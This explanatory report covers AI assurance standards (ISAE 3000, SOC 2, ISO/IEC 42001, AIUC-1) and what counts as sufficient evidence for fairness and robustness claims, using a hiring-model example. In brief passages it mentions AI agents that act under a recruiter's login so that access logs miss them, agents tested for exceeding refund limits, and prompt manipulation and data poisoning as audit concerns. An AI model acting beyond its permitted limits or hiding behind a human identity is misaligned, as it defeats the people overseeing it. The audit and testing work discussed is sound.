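# AI assurance standards and sufficient evidence for fairness and robustness

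## What an assurance engagement is and why AI systems strain it

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner tests a claim against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. The best-known kind is the audit of a company's accounts. Practitioners also give assurance on greenhouse gas statements and compliance with particular laws, and some now do so for AI systems. The makers and users of these systems describe them as fair or robust, and customers and regulators would like someone independent to check those claims.

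Two kinds of standard can govern AI assurance work. An adapted framework is a general assurance or IT audit standard that practitioners apply to AI, although it has no AI-specific criteria. One example is SOC 2, a report on a service company's controls. A purpose-built standard sets criteria, tests or evidence requirements specific to AI systems. The dispute over which serves better is largely about how much evidence a practitioner needs before calling a system fair or robust, and whether a standard can specify that in advance.

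The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing and assurance standards for use worldwide. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information. The example of a hiring model shows how an engagement under ISAE 3000 works.

### The parties and the claim

Suppose an employer receives thousands of job applications a month and uses a model to score them and select the best for interviews. The employer says the model treats women and men evenly and wants an outsider to confirm it.

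The IAASB distinguishes five roles. The employer is the responsible party, because it answers for the system's decisions. The measurer or evaluator calculates the figures, and could be the employer's own data team or a testing firm. The engaging party agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner. Here that is also the employer, though it could be a regulator. The practitioner gathers evidence and gives the conclusion. The intended users are the people who will use the report to make decisions, such as a regulator or a recruitment agency that sends the employer candidates. One organisation can hold several of these roles, but the practitioner can never be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, someone else measures the system and the practitioner checks the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also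 measures the system, so it must be able to test a model as well as audit.

The material the practitioner examines also has two layers. The underlying subject matter is the thing being measured, here the model's decisions on some set of applications. The subject matter information is the result of measuring it against criteria, here the employer's statement and the figures in it. A misstatement is a difference between the employer's statement and what a correct measurement would have given. The conclusion therefore applies to a particular statement about the model, not to the model in general.

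Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement, and under ISAE 3000 the practitioner should not accept the work unless the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria are relevant to users' decisions and complete enough to omit nothing that could change those decisions. They are reliable, meaning that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results from them. They are also neutral and understandable to users.

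"The system is fair" supplies no such benchmark. Two competent practitioners could examine the same log of decisions and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake, if one compared the share of each group that reached interview and the other compared how often the model rejected good candidates in each group. The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as suitable criteria, because without a frame of reference any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) proposes an auditable alternative, which is that the system produces balanced selection rates within a defined tolerance, measured against a named standard. The employer's claim might read: "From 1 January to 30 June 2026, version 4 of the screening model passed women to interview at no less than 0.80 times the rate for men, across all completed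 applications for customer-service posts." Unlike the original claim, this one is specific enough for a practitioner to find it false.

The new claim, however, does not cover older applicants or other posts, and it leaves open whether the model picks the right women. The IAASB permits an engagement on one aspect of a wider subject when only that aspect has suitable criteria. It notes that the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject, though a press release announcing a "fairness audit" is likely to omit this.

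Someone also has to choose the 0.80 figure. Criteria that come from law, or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, count as established, and practitioners may presume them suitable if they are relevant to users' needs and nothing indicates otherwise. Practitioners can't presume that criteria the parties write for one engagement are suitable, so they have to judge them case by case. According to Brown, most criteria in AI auditing are still of this kind. For example, an employer might calculate six fairness metrics (numbers comparing how a system treats groups) and publish the one on which its model does best. The resulting claim would be precise, but its neutrality would be doubtful because the employer chose the metric after seeing the results.

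### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Once the claim is settled, the practitioner collects evidence: the decision log, the employer's calculation, and perhaps the results of rerunning the model on stored applications. The IAASB requires sufficient appropriate evidence. Sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness measures its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability.

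The higher the risk that the employer's statement is materially wrong, the more evidence the practitioner is likely to need. An error is material if it could reasonably influence the users' decisions. Reporting a true ratio of 0.79 as 0.81 would be material because it moves the model across the tolerance, but reporting 0.91 as 0.92 probably would not be. Better evidence reduces the amount needed, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

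The IAASB divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into three components. Inherent risk is how prone the statement is to error before anyone applies controls, and it would be high if the employer had trained its model on ten years of its own past hiring. Control risk is the chance that the employer's own checks, such as a weekly comparison of pass rates, fail to catch the error. Detection risk is the chance that the practitioner's procedures also miss it, and is the only component the practitioner directly influences.

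Risk also affects the quality of evidence, because it determines which evidence is relevant. Suppose a third of applicants leave the gender field blank and a program guesses their gender from their first names. Another 10,000 decisions with guessed labels would add almost nothing, because the practitioner needs evidence about the labels themselves. The IAASB gives rules of thumb for reliability and warns that they have exceptions. Evidence from outside the organisation is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, evidence practitioners obtain directly is more reliable than what they infer, and documents are more reliable than recollection. By these rules, the practitioner's own rerun of the model is more reliable than a slide from the data team. The practitioner must also ask management for a signed statement that the figures are right, but this is never sufficient evidence on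 its own.

The practitioner aims to provide either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance, the higher level, requires enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and ends in a positive opinion that the employer's statement is fairly stated in all material respects. Limited assurance accepts a higher risk. The practitioner may select fewer applications and rely more on questions to staff, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the statement is materially wrong. Limited assurance can range from just above a trivial increase in the reader's confidence to just below reasonable assurance, so the report has to summarise the work performed.

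Limited assurance requires less work than reasonable assurance, but its other requirements are no lower. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and materiality stays the same. The parties may not switch to limited assurance just because the evidence is insufficient for a reasonable assurance conclusion. A practitioner who cannot get the necessary evidence faces a scope limitation, and must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows it.

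### Testing, certification and assurance

The phrase "AI audit" covers different kinds of work. An engineer who runs an employer's hiring model on 5,000 applications and records the pass rates is testing the model. A certification body that checks the employer against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, examines how the employer governs its AI through policies, risk assessments and records. An assurance practitioner takes a claim about the model, weighs the test results and other evidence, and gives an independent opinion on whether the claim holds.

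Brown points out that an employer can hold the certificate and still run a model that screens out women. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal treatment of AI agents, similarly distinguishes certification, which is evidence of an organisation's process for governing its systems, from an ISAE 3000 engagement, which can address the conduct of one system. An assurance engagement may also take a process as its subject, so a reader has to check the claim as well as the type of report.

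Official usage is looser. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation, and lists techniques ranging from risk assessment to mathematical proof. A company's in-house test would qualify under this definition. But the guidance also treats agreed benchmarks as necessary, stating that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

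Much of what researchers call auditing would not count as assurance under ISAE 3000. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a literature review on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. More than 66 per cent were concepts or proposals. The review concluded that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

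### Where AI systems strain the model

In conventional screening software, a programmer writes each rule. A practitioner can read the line that rejects applicants without a driving licence, test it a few times, and conclude how it will treat every application, provided nobody alters the code. A trained model's behaviour depends on many numerical weights, and reading them does not reliably reveal how it will treat a given CV. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports that audit firms using "black-box" AI tools also find it hard to understand how the tools arrive at their outputs.

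A practitioner who cannot infer a model's behaviour from its code has to infer it from a sample of cases, which introduces sampling error. This is the difference between a figure for the sample and the figure for the whole population that is due only to chance in which cases were drawn. Suppose the practitioner draws 400 women's and 400 men's applications at random, checks each against the original file, and finds that the model passed 120 women (30 per cent) and 144 men (36 per cent). The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.83, above the tolerance of 0.80, but a second draw would give a somewhat different ratio.

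A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range, calculated from the sample, that shows how far the true value might plausibly be from the sample figure. The method used to calculate it would capture the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated samples. The interval for the women's pass rate is roughly 25.5 to 34.5 per cent. The interval for the ratio is 0.68 to 1.02, so the sample is compatible with both a clear breach of the tolerance and no gap at all. The sample therefore cannot support the employer's claim, even though its ratio of 0.83 looks like a pass.

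Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. If the pass rates stayed at 30 and 36 per cent, the practitioner would need about 9,500 applications from each group to bring the lower end of the interval above 0.80. If the ratio had been 0.95, with men still at 36 per cent, about 480 from each group would have been enough.

The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If half the gender labels were wrong, the interval would not show it. The "95 per cent" is also not the level of assurance, which in the IAASB's view cannot ordinarily be quantified.

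Sample size is harder to work out when outputs vary between runs. If the screening model is a language model that chooses its words partly at random, the same CV may pass on one run and fail on the next. Running 40 applications ten times each yields 400 outputs, which reveal a good deal about the model's consistency on those 40 applicants but little about the thousands of others. Brown asks how many inferences (single runs of a model) make a sufficient sample, and how a practitioner should treat variation when the claim being assessed is about that variation. As of May 2026, neither question had a settled answer.

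Brown contrasts this with financial statements, which are generally deterministic. The contrast is fair but a little overdrawn, because accounts also contain estimates, such as expected losses on loans, that auditors have to assess. When the IAASB reviewed its standard on estimates, respondents reported continuing trouble with developing the auditor's own figure or range (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026). AI makes uncertain quantities the main subject of an engagement rather than one part of it.

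The system can also change after it is tested. In August, for example, the supplier might replace the underlying model, or a nearby factory might close and change the mix of people who apply. Such change, whether in the data a system receives or in how it behaves, is called drift. The IAASB ordinarily confines conclusions about processes to the period the engagement covers, and it gives practitioners no duty to carry out further procedures on the subject after the date of the report. Readers of annual accounts are used to this, but a recruitment agency deciding in October whether to trust the model wants to know how it works then, and a sound report on January to June may not help it much. Accountants have discussed continuous auditing, with reports issued at or shortly after the events they cover, since the late 1980s, but the IAASB acknowledges that its standards do not address it and gives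 the matter low priority.

### What "define sufficient evidence" could mean

Whether a standard can define sufficient evidence for such systems depends on what counts as a definition. A fixed number, such as a minimum of 1,000 tested applications from each group, would let anyone check that a practitioner had complied, but the sample needed varies with the ratio. For the hiring model, 1,000 is about twice the number needed if the ratio is 0.95, and about a tenth of the number needed if it is 0.83.

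The standard might instead set out a procedure for choosing the sample size. It would fix a confidence level and a decision rule, such as requiring the lower end of the 95 per cent interval to lie above the tolerance, and the sample size would then depend on the case. Statisticians calculate it in advance with a power analysis, which finds how large a sample must be to have a given chance of detecting a difference of a stated size. The size should be set before testing begins, because a tester who keeps adding applications and stops at the first favourable result will pass too many bad models.

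The least demanding reading is a duty to justify, under which practitioners choose the amount of evidence themselves and record their reasons. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) allows more than one of these readings. It lists several ways to determine whether evidence is sufficient and appropriate, including statistical tests, power analysis, and judging whether an organisation's justification for an important decision is reasonable.

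ISAE 3000 requires sufficient evidence but leaves practitioners to judge what is sufficient. The IAASB reasons that engagements vary too widely for a standard to anticipate every circumstance. Practitioners must, however, document their work so that an experienced practitioner with no connection to the engagement can understand the significant judgements. The audits of very large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act give some idea of how this works in practice. The European Commission modelled its audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, whose firm sells AI audits and lobbied for that choice, the auditors coped with questions of procedure, but each firm had to develop its own criteria for sufficient evidence of how algorithms actually behaved.

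Each practitioner now has to devise a defensible number or procedure alone when assessing claims about fairness or robustness. A standard written for AI would improve on this if it supplied one for at least some of those claims. The IAASB has written subject-specific standards before, including ISSA 5000 for sustainability reporting, which it issued in late 2024. Once ISSA 5000 takes effect, practitioners must use it if they want to claim compliance with the board's standards in that field (IAASB, 2025). The board's work on AI is at an earlier stage. The IAASB announced that its staff proposed adding AI assurance to the board's catalogue of technology issues in June 2026, and that a report on the various engagements practitioners now perform under ISAE 3000 was due before the board in December.

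## What adapted IT audit frameworks can show about an AI system

Suppose the employer in the hiring example rents its screening model from a vendor that runs it online for many employers. If the employer asks for independent evidence about the service, the vendor may well provide a SOC 2 report. Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026), a guide from a firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, calls SOC 2 one of the most important trust signals for online software companies. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria, which licensed accountants use to examine a company's controls. Controls are routine checks and restrictions that limit known risks, such as a rule that a second person must approve every software release.

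### A SOC 2 examination step by step

The vendor's management first writes a description of its system: the service, the software and infrastructure, the people and procedures that run it, the data it handles, and what the vendor has promised its customers. SOC 2 has one set of criteria for this description and another for the controls, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). The description must also cover serious incidents and significant changes during the period. An employer could learn from it that a model scores the applicants and that the vendor retrained the model in March. The criteria do not require the vendor to state how often the model is wrong.

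Management then signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls were suitably designed to meet the vendor's commitments. In the fuller type of report, management also asserts that the controls worked throughout the period. The practitioner tests these claims. They can all be true even if the vendor's model passes women to interview at 0.60 times the rate for men.

The practitioner measures the controls against the trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every examination includes security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others. The AICPA defines processing integrity as processing that is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised to meet the company's objectives. The company sets those objectives, so this category does not necessarily cover a model's accuracy.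 If the vendor's objective is to return a score for every application within an hour, the practitioner can check that no application went missing and that each score reached the right employer. The practitioner would check whether high scorers turn out to be good at the job only if the vendor had made that an objective too.

In a Type I examination, the practitioner assesses only whether the controls were suitably designed at one point in time, while a Type II examination also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, as Control Institute's *Availability Criteria (A1)* explains. The table shows what Type II tests of three common areas might look like for the hiring vendor.

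| Area | A typical test | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Compare the dates on which staff left with the dates on which the vendor closed their accounts | Former staff could not reach the model or the applicants' files | Whether the training data resembled the people who now apply |
| Change management | Inspect the test and approval records for a sample of releases | The vendor authorised its changes to the model | Whether the approved version is accurate or treats groups evenly |
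| Incidents | Follow a sample of logged incidents from first report to repair | The vendor deals with the failures it notices | Failures that nobody logged, such as a slow fall in women's pass rate |

These tests have become more demanding. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the AICPA stressed in its 2022 revision that nobody should approve or test their own changes, and that companies should revoke departing remote staff's access at once. 三村 (2026), in the Japanese article *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点*, describes a newer problem, a blind spot in access management that arises when AI agents use human identities. If an agent works under a recruiter's login, the access log shows an authorised recruiter, and a practitioner who compares the log with the staff list will find nothing wrong.

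The practitioner's report contains an opinion on the description and the controls. A Type II report also lists each test and its result, so a careful reader can see that the practitioner inspected release approvals and did not run the model. Because the opinion gives reasonable assurance, an employer who sees an unqualified one may think it covers the product, when it covers the controls the vendor described.

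### Approved releases and fair outputs

A test of change management gives good evidence with little work. Suppose the vendor made 120 changes between January and June and the practitioner draws 25 of them at random. If 12 of the 120 had gone out without approval, the sample would include none of them only about 5 per cent of the time. If all 25 sampled changes were approved, it is therefore unlikely that as many as a tenth of the 120 were not. A practitioner who needs more certainty can inspect all 120, which eliminates sampling error.

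The same practitioner would need thousands of applications to test the model's selection rates, about 9,500 from each group in the earlier example. Each release can be checked individually for approval, but no single interview decision can breach a selection-rate tolerance, because the tolerance applies to a ratio calculated over the whole set of decisions. The practitioner could read 25 rejections, find every one defensible, and still know nothing about that ratio. Every unapproved release is also a failure, whereas a rejection may not be, because a screening model is supposed to reject people.

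IT auditors can rely on an ordinary automated rule after a few tests and evidence that nobody altered it, which is why they give so much weight to access and changes. The same evidence is not enough for a trained model. Its results can also drift without a new release, which leaves auditors no change record to sample.

Change records can still support a fairness claim. If a testing firm measured version 4 of the model in February, its result is relevant to the months to June only if version 4 stayed in use, and a SOC 2 practitioner is well placed to verify that.

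### Bringing bias into a SOC 2 examination

A vendor can make a SOC 2 report more relevant to its model's behaviour by treating bias as a risk its controls must address. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends this kind of adaptation. The trust services criteria draw on a general model of internal control that includes risk assessment, and a company can cover AI risks in that assessment. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* names data quality, model reliability, bias and explainability among the risks to monitor.

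How much an audit of this kind can show depends on how the vendor words the control. Suppose the control requires a data scientist to calculate the ratio of women's pass rate to men's each month and a manager to review it. If the figure for May is 0.71 and the manager signs the sheet and files it, the control has operated as written. A good practitioner would object to the design, but would have to rely on general criteria to do so. If the control instead requires the vendor to withdraw any version whose ratio falls below 0.80, the practitioner can recalculate the monthly figures and check whether the vendor acted on them.

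That second control would give an employer useful information, and it is probably as close as SOC 2 comes to a finding on fairness. But the vendor has chosen the threshold, the groups, the number of applications and how to treat people who left the gender field blank. The trust services criteria would not require a practitioner to reject a threshold of 0.70 in favour of 0.80. Two vendors could both receive clean opinions on their controls while monitoring different things to different tolerances.

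### Certificates for AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 deals with AI directly. To be certified, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility for them, and manage the data it uses to build them. At the hiring vendor, a certifier would expect to see an assessment of how the screening model could harm applicants and some record of where the training data came from. No SOC 2 criterion specifically requires either document. The certificate therefore shows more than a SOC 2 report about how the vendor governs bias and training data, though the certifier does not have to measure the model's selection rates. The certificate also provides less published evidence than a Type II report, which lists the auditor's tests and their results.

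ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025 for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. It aims to make certifiers competent and their audits consistent, which should make their certificates comparable. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in Compact, a KPMG magazine on IT and auditing, calls the standard a valuable step that is new, not yet widely adopted and narrow in scope. Certifiers still examine a management system, and the article points out that the standard does not cover assurance of individual AI systems. It adds that nobody has yet aligned the standard with ISAE 3000 or SOC 2. The article concludes that neither ISO standard alone can give the level of assurance that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

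### The proposed 2027 trust services criteria

Without AI criteria, practitioners have to decide for themselves what evidence to request from an AI vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, reported in August 2026 that auditors improvise these requests. The Alliance has a stake in this, since it offers a rival scheme based on its own AI Controls Matrix, but its finding is unsurprising. If the criteria cover changes but not models, one practitioner may ask for bias test results while another may accept a release approval.

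Two months later the AICPA published a draft revision of the trust services criteria. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add requirements in areas that need more attention. It also includes new material on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (feeding a model instructions that make it misbehave), data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data, and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier adoption allowed.

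By Umesh's account, the draft adds AI points of focus to SOC 2 but no AI criteria. A point of focus has a lower status than a criterion and is listed under one to help people apply it. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point of focus, and that the company and its auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. A vendor with no model monitoring could therefore still receive a clean opinion if its other controls satisfied the criterion that monitoring falls under.

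The change could still matter in practice. A published list gives practitioners a common starting point, which should reduce the improvisation the Alliance found, and a vendor that ignores an item will have to explain why. Several of the seven items, especially training data and drift, are close to what SOC 2 now leaves untested. But a point of focus on model monitoring directs attention to whether the vendor monitors its model. It doesn't specify what the monitoring must find, and none of the items Umesh lists is a measure of fairness or accuracy.

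In November 2026, the AICPA opened a second consultation, on the criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It is also pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard built for AI agents, in an offering that Journal of Accountancy expects to launch fully in early 2027. The pairing suggests that the AICPA sees a demand that SOC 2 alone does not meet.

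### Brown's case for keeping the framework

Brown (May 2026) makes the best argument for adaptation, which rests on ISAE 3000 and the equivalent US attestation standards rather than on SOC 2. These standards are not confined to controls, so a practitioner can use them to test any claim that has suitable criteria, including a claim about selection rates. SOC 2 comes with criteria, though most concern something other than the model's behaviour. A practitioner can examine that behaviour under ISAE 3000, but someone has to supply the criteria.

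Brown divides the remaining work into two kinds. The first is setting rules for practitioners' independence, firms' quality control, the contents of reports and the forms an opinion can take. Accountants have spent decades on these rules, and Brown argues that an AI profession that started from scratch would waste time and might end up with weaker ones. The second is writing criteria and developing technical methods for AI, which Brown thinks deserves the effort. Environmental auditing, cybersecurity assurance and sustainability reporting all needed similar development before they matured.

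Brown also argues that the flexibility of ISAE 3000 is an advantage in itself. ISO and other bodies are developing technical standards for AI systems, but these will take time, and people will still make new and specific claims that no fixed test covers. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can agree to assess such a claim once someone can state suitable criteria for it, without waiting for a technical standard.

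This is a strong case, and Brown concedes three gaps in it:

- **Criteria.** Measures of bias vary with the use, the community and the law, and nobody has standardised safety criteria for generative systems.
- **Guidance on variable outputs.** Accountants have not settled how ideas such as materiality apply to a system whose results are uncertain. With an interval as wide as the one in the earlier sample, it is not obvious when a claim of 0.83 becomes a material misstatement.
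- **Competence.** The people best able to test a model often lack assurance training, and trained practitioners often cannot test a model. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is working on a code of conduct and a way of recognising training, but Brown describes these efforts as early.

Most of what a reader would want to know about sufficient evidence falls within the first two gaps, and ISAE 3000 leaves sufficiency to the practitioner's judgement. Brown would agree that AI needs its own content, and differs from people who want purpose-built standards largely on where to put it. Even that disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Brown welcomes new AI schemes that have published criteria, an independent assessor and a structured report, and wants them to adopt the vocabulary and duties of ISAE 3000.

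The precedents also partly support both sides. Practitioners gave assurance on sustainability reports under ISAE 3000 for years, which shows that a general standard can serve a new subject, but the IAASB still went on to write ISSA 5000 specifically for sustainability.

Legislators are starting to ask the same questions. In April 2026 Virginia directed a legislative commission to study whether the state could have independent organisations that verify AI models, and to report by 1 November. The commission also had to consider whether identifiable and measurable metrics for risk are available. Brown says that the commission's questions match the structure of ISAE 3000 almost one for one. That seems right for the questions about who verifies and how they report, but ISAE 3000 leaves the question about metrics open.

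Compact argues that auditors should start without waiting for standards, because they can already rely on creativity, general IT audit experience and professional judgement. It recommends combining a review of the controls around a system with direct tests of its outputs, such as measuring bias or feeding the system difficult inputs. Nothing in ISAE 3000 prevents this combination, and the direct tests answer the complaint that IT auditors look only at paperwork.

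However, Compact's own worked example shows how easily an audit can return to checking process instead of results. To assess the fairness of SmartLoan-App, a fictional system that decides who gets a loan, the auditor evaluates how the system defines and measures fairness, how it finds and reduces bias, and how its design takes account of diversity. These are sensible checks, but a lender could do well on all of them and still have an unfair model, because none sets a result that the model must reach. Compact says auditors should tailor criteria to each system and acknowledges that audits may become inconsistent as a result. To address this, it suggests using recognised frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006, along with criteria defined for the context. But Compact also says that the two ISO standards do not provide assurance on an individual system, so the auditor would still have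 to write the criteria that matter most for fairness.

### Principles and technology-specific rules

In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three of its auditing standards: ISA 330 on how auditors respond to risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence, and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, in which auditors compare figures to see whether they fit together. The drafts update the definition of audit evidence for digital information and strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The board concluded that standards based on principles would withstand rapid technological change better than technology-specific rules. Comments are due by 15 December 2026.

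The history of SOC 2 gives this view some support. The trust services criteria now in force date from 2017, when few accountants would have written a rule about prompt manipulation, but a general duty to judge the reliability of information applies to language models just as well as it did to the systems of the time.

The drafts carry over to AI assurance only in part, because they concern audits of financial statements. ISAE 3000 practitioners may take guidance from the auditing standards but do not have to follow them. Neither the drafts nor the AICPA's October 2026 practice aid on AI is about giving an opinion on a model. The board is mostly considering technology that companies use for financial reporting and auditors use in their own work. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the practice aid covers AI in companies' financial reporting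 and in the audit itself.

The board's preference for principles is also not a reason to reject a standard for fairness claims. A rule that women must reach interview at no less than 0.80 times the rate for men doesn't depend on any technology, and it applies equally to human recruiters and models. Someone who accepts that rules about particular tools go out of date can still want a fixed method for measuring selection rates.

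ISA 330 requires a company's auditor to carry out substantive procedures, meaning direct tests of the figures, on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, however good the company's controls are. Evidence about controls can reduce this work but cannot replace it, so an auditor who tested only controls would not have sufficient evidence for an opinion on the figures. By the same reasoning, a SOC 2 report on the hiring vendor is not sufficient evidence about the model's decisions, because it tests the vendor's controls and not the decisions themselves.

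In the United States, rules from financial audits reach AI work more directly. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes the attestation standards as layered. AT-C 105 applies to every engagement, AT-C 205 applies to examinations that give reasonable assurance on someone else's claim, and further sections add requirements for particular subjects. Where these standards don't cover an issue, practitioners often borrow from the auditing standards, which can lead to differences in practice between firms. In February 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed a revision that would bring the two sets of standards closer together.

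The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the auditing standards for US government bodies, agreed that the proposed revision of AT-C 205 would appropriately align reasonable assurance in an examination with reasonable assurance in an audit of accounts (GAO, 2026). It also urged the board to plan how to carry later changes to the auditing standards into the attestation standards, since otherwise practice would diverge again. The revision would take effect for engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. Practitioners examining a fairness claim or a vendor's controls under AT-C 205 would then work to evidence requirements closer to those for audits of accounts. For example, they might have to look harder at where the vendor's decision log came from, but they would still have no rule for how many decisions to test.

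Such a rule would clearly belong among the layered structure's sections for particular subjects. The February proposal would add two sections there, but both are on sustainability rather than AI.

The IAASB's plans are similarly open. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) records that the board added "Other Subject Matter-Specific Assurance Engagements" to its programme in March 2026. The board is gathering information during 2026 and has not decided on the next step. The plan does not name AI, and its only example is assurance on digital tagging, in which companies attach machine-readable labels to the figures in their reports. The board wants to know how close such engagements are to general-purpose external reporting, because that affects whether they fall within its remit. Tags on published accounts are very close to it, but a claim about how a vendor's model treats job applicants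 is much further away. The IAASB could therefore decide that a standard for such claims is outside its remit, despite its staff's June proposal on AI assurance.

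## What purpose-built AI assurance standards specify

While the IAASB considers its remit, an insurance start-up, the German accountancy institute, an industry association and a German government agency have each published a standard for checking AI systems, and Europe's standards bodies are drafting more. All of them contain requirements specific to AI, but whether they settle how much evidence is enough depends on the kind of requirements they contain.

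The hiring vendor's model illustrates three kinds of requirement. An existence requirement means the vendor must have something in place, such as a bias policy, a log or a filter, and the auditor confirms that it is there. A testing requirement means someone must run a test, such as comparing women's and men's pass rates every three months. A result requirement means the system must reach a set level in that test, such as a ratio of at least 0.80 between the two rates. A vendor whose ratio is 0.60 can meet the first two requirements but would fail the third.

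### AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents

In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds as well as producing text. In July 2026 AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* and the full text of the standard's latest release, dated 15 July, to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 51 requirements in force, on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

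Requirement D002 deals with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The vendor must appoint outside experts to test for them at least every three months. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, myctrl.tools' online copy of the requirement, lists it as mandatory and describes the typical evidence as a report from the testers that covers the risks they tested, their method, their findings, and deadlines for fixing any problems.

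The only number in D002 is the three months, so it sets no minimum number of test questions and no maximum rate of false answers. Suppose testers put 300 questions to each of two vendors' customer-service agents, and one agent invents 45 answers while the other invents three. Both vendors meet D002 if they file the report and schedule the repairs. AIUC reviews the assessment before it issues a certificate and could turn the first vendor down, but vendors and buyers can't tell from D002 how many invented answers would be too many.

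Six other requirements call for tests. One requires the vendor to test before deployment, and the other five require outside tests of harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, customer-specific risks, the agent's use of tools, and resistance to attack. The remaining 44 are existence requirements. Roughly 28 of them concern safeguards such as input filters and access limits, and 16 concern policies, plans and reviews. None of the 51 sets a pass rate. The text gives only one performance figure, a 10 per cent rise or fall in evaluation results, as an example of a change that might be large enough to need formal approval.

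AIUC lists bias among harmful outputs, along with offensive content and angry responses. For third-party testing of these outputs, it suggests benchmarks like ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. A screening agent could pass women at 60% of the rate for men without writing an offensive sentence. The quarterly tests would have to cover unequal selection if the vendor added it to its own list of risks, but the vendor decides whether to add it.

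The company has a reasonable argument for leaving acceptance levels to others. Its submission describes a bank whose agent might issue an unauthorised refund. The bank first limits which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can spend. An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed those limits, and a report records the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs, retest and remaining risk. The bank, not the tester, decides whether to accept that risk. A single maximum error rate would be wrong for most agents, because a rate that is tolerable in a restaurant guide would be too high in advice on drug doses.

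But a buyer needs the test results to make that decision. KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff to collect their expertise, had gained an AIUC-1 certificate after more than 900 technical tests. The number of tests means little without the number of failures. If 150 of the tests had checked for hallucinations, using a random sample of realistic questions, and the agent had failed none, a true failure rate above 2 per cent would be unlikely. If it had failed 15, the best estimate would be 10 per cent. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk.

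### Who writes, tests, certifies and insures

The most serious objection to AIUC-1 is that one company, AIUC, has several roles in the scheme. AIUC accredits the outside auditors who assess a vendor's controls, runs the recurring technical tests itself, and issues the certificate. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC also wrote the standard and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, a US assessment firm, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) also audits operational controls for the scheme, as BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains.

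According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team first helps the client fix gaps in its policies and technology, then runs the technical tests. The audit comes after that. Accountants regard checking one's own work as a threat to independence, and a team that has helped repair an agent has some reason to want it to pass.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid agencies to rate the securities they issued and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that the company's insurance business gives it the opposite incentive, because AIUC would bear the losses if certified agents failed.

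This reply is somewhat persuasive for failures that lead to claims. If an agent invents a discount and the customer insists on it, the business can calculate its loss and file a claim with the insurer. The reply is much less persuasive for fairness. A woman whom a screening model wrongly rejects will usually not learn why, so she is unlikely to make a claim, and the insurer's losses will not show that the model was unfair.

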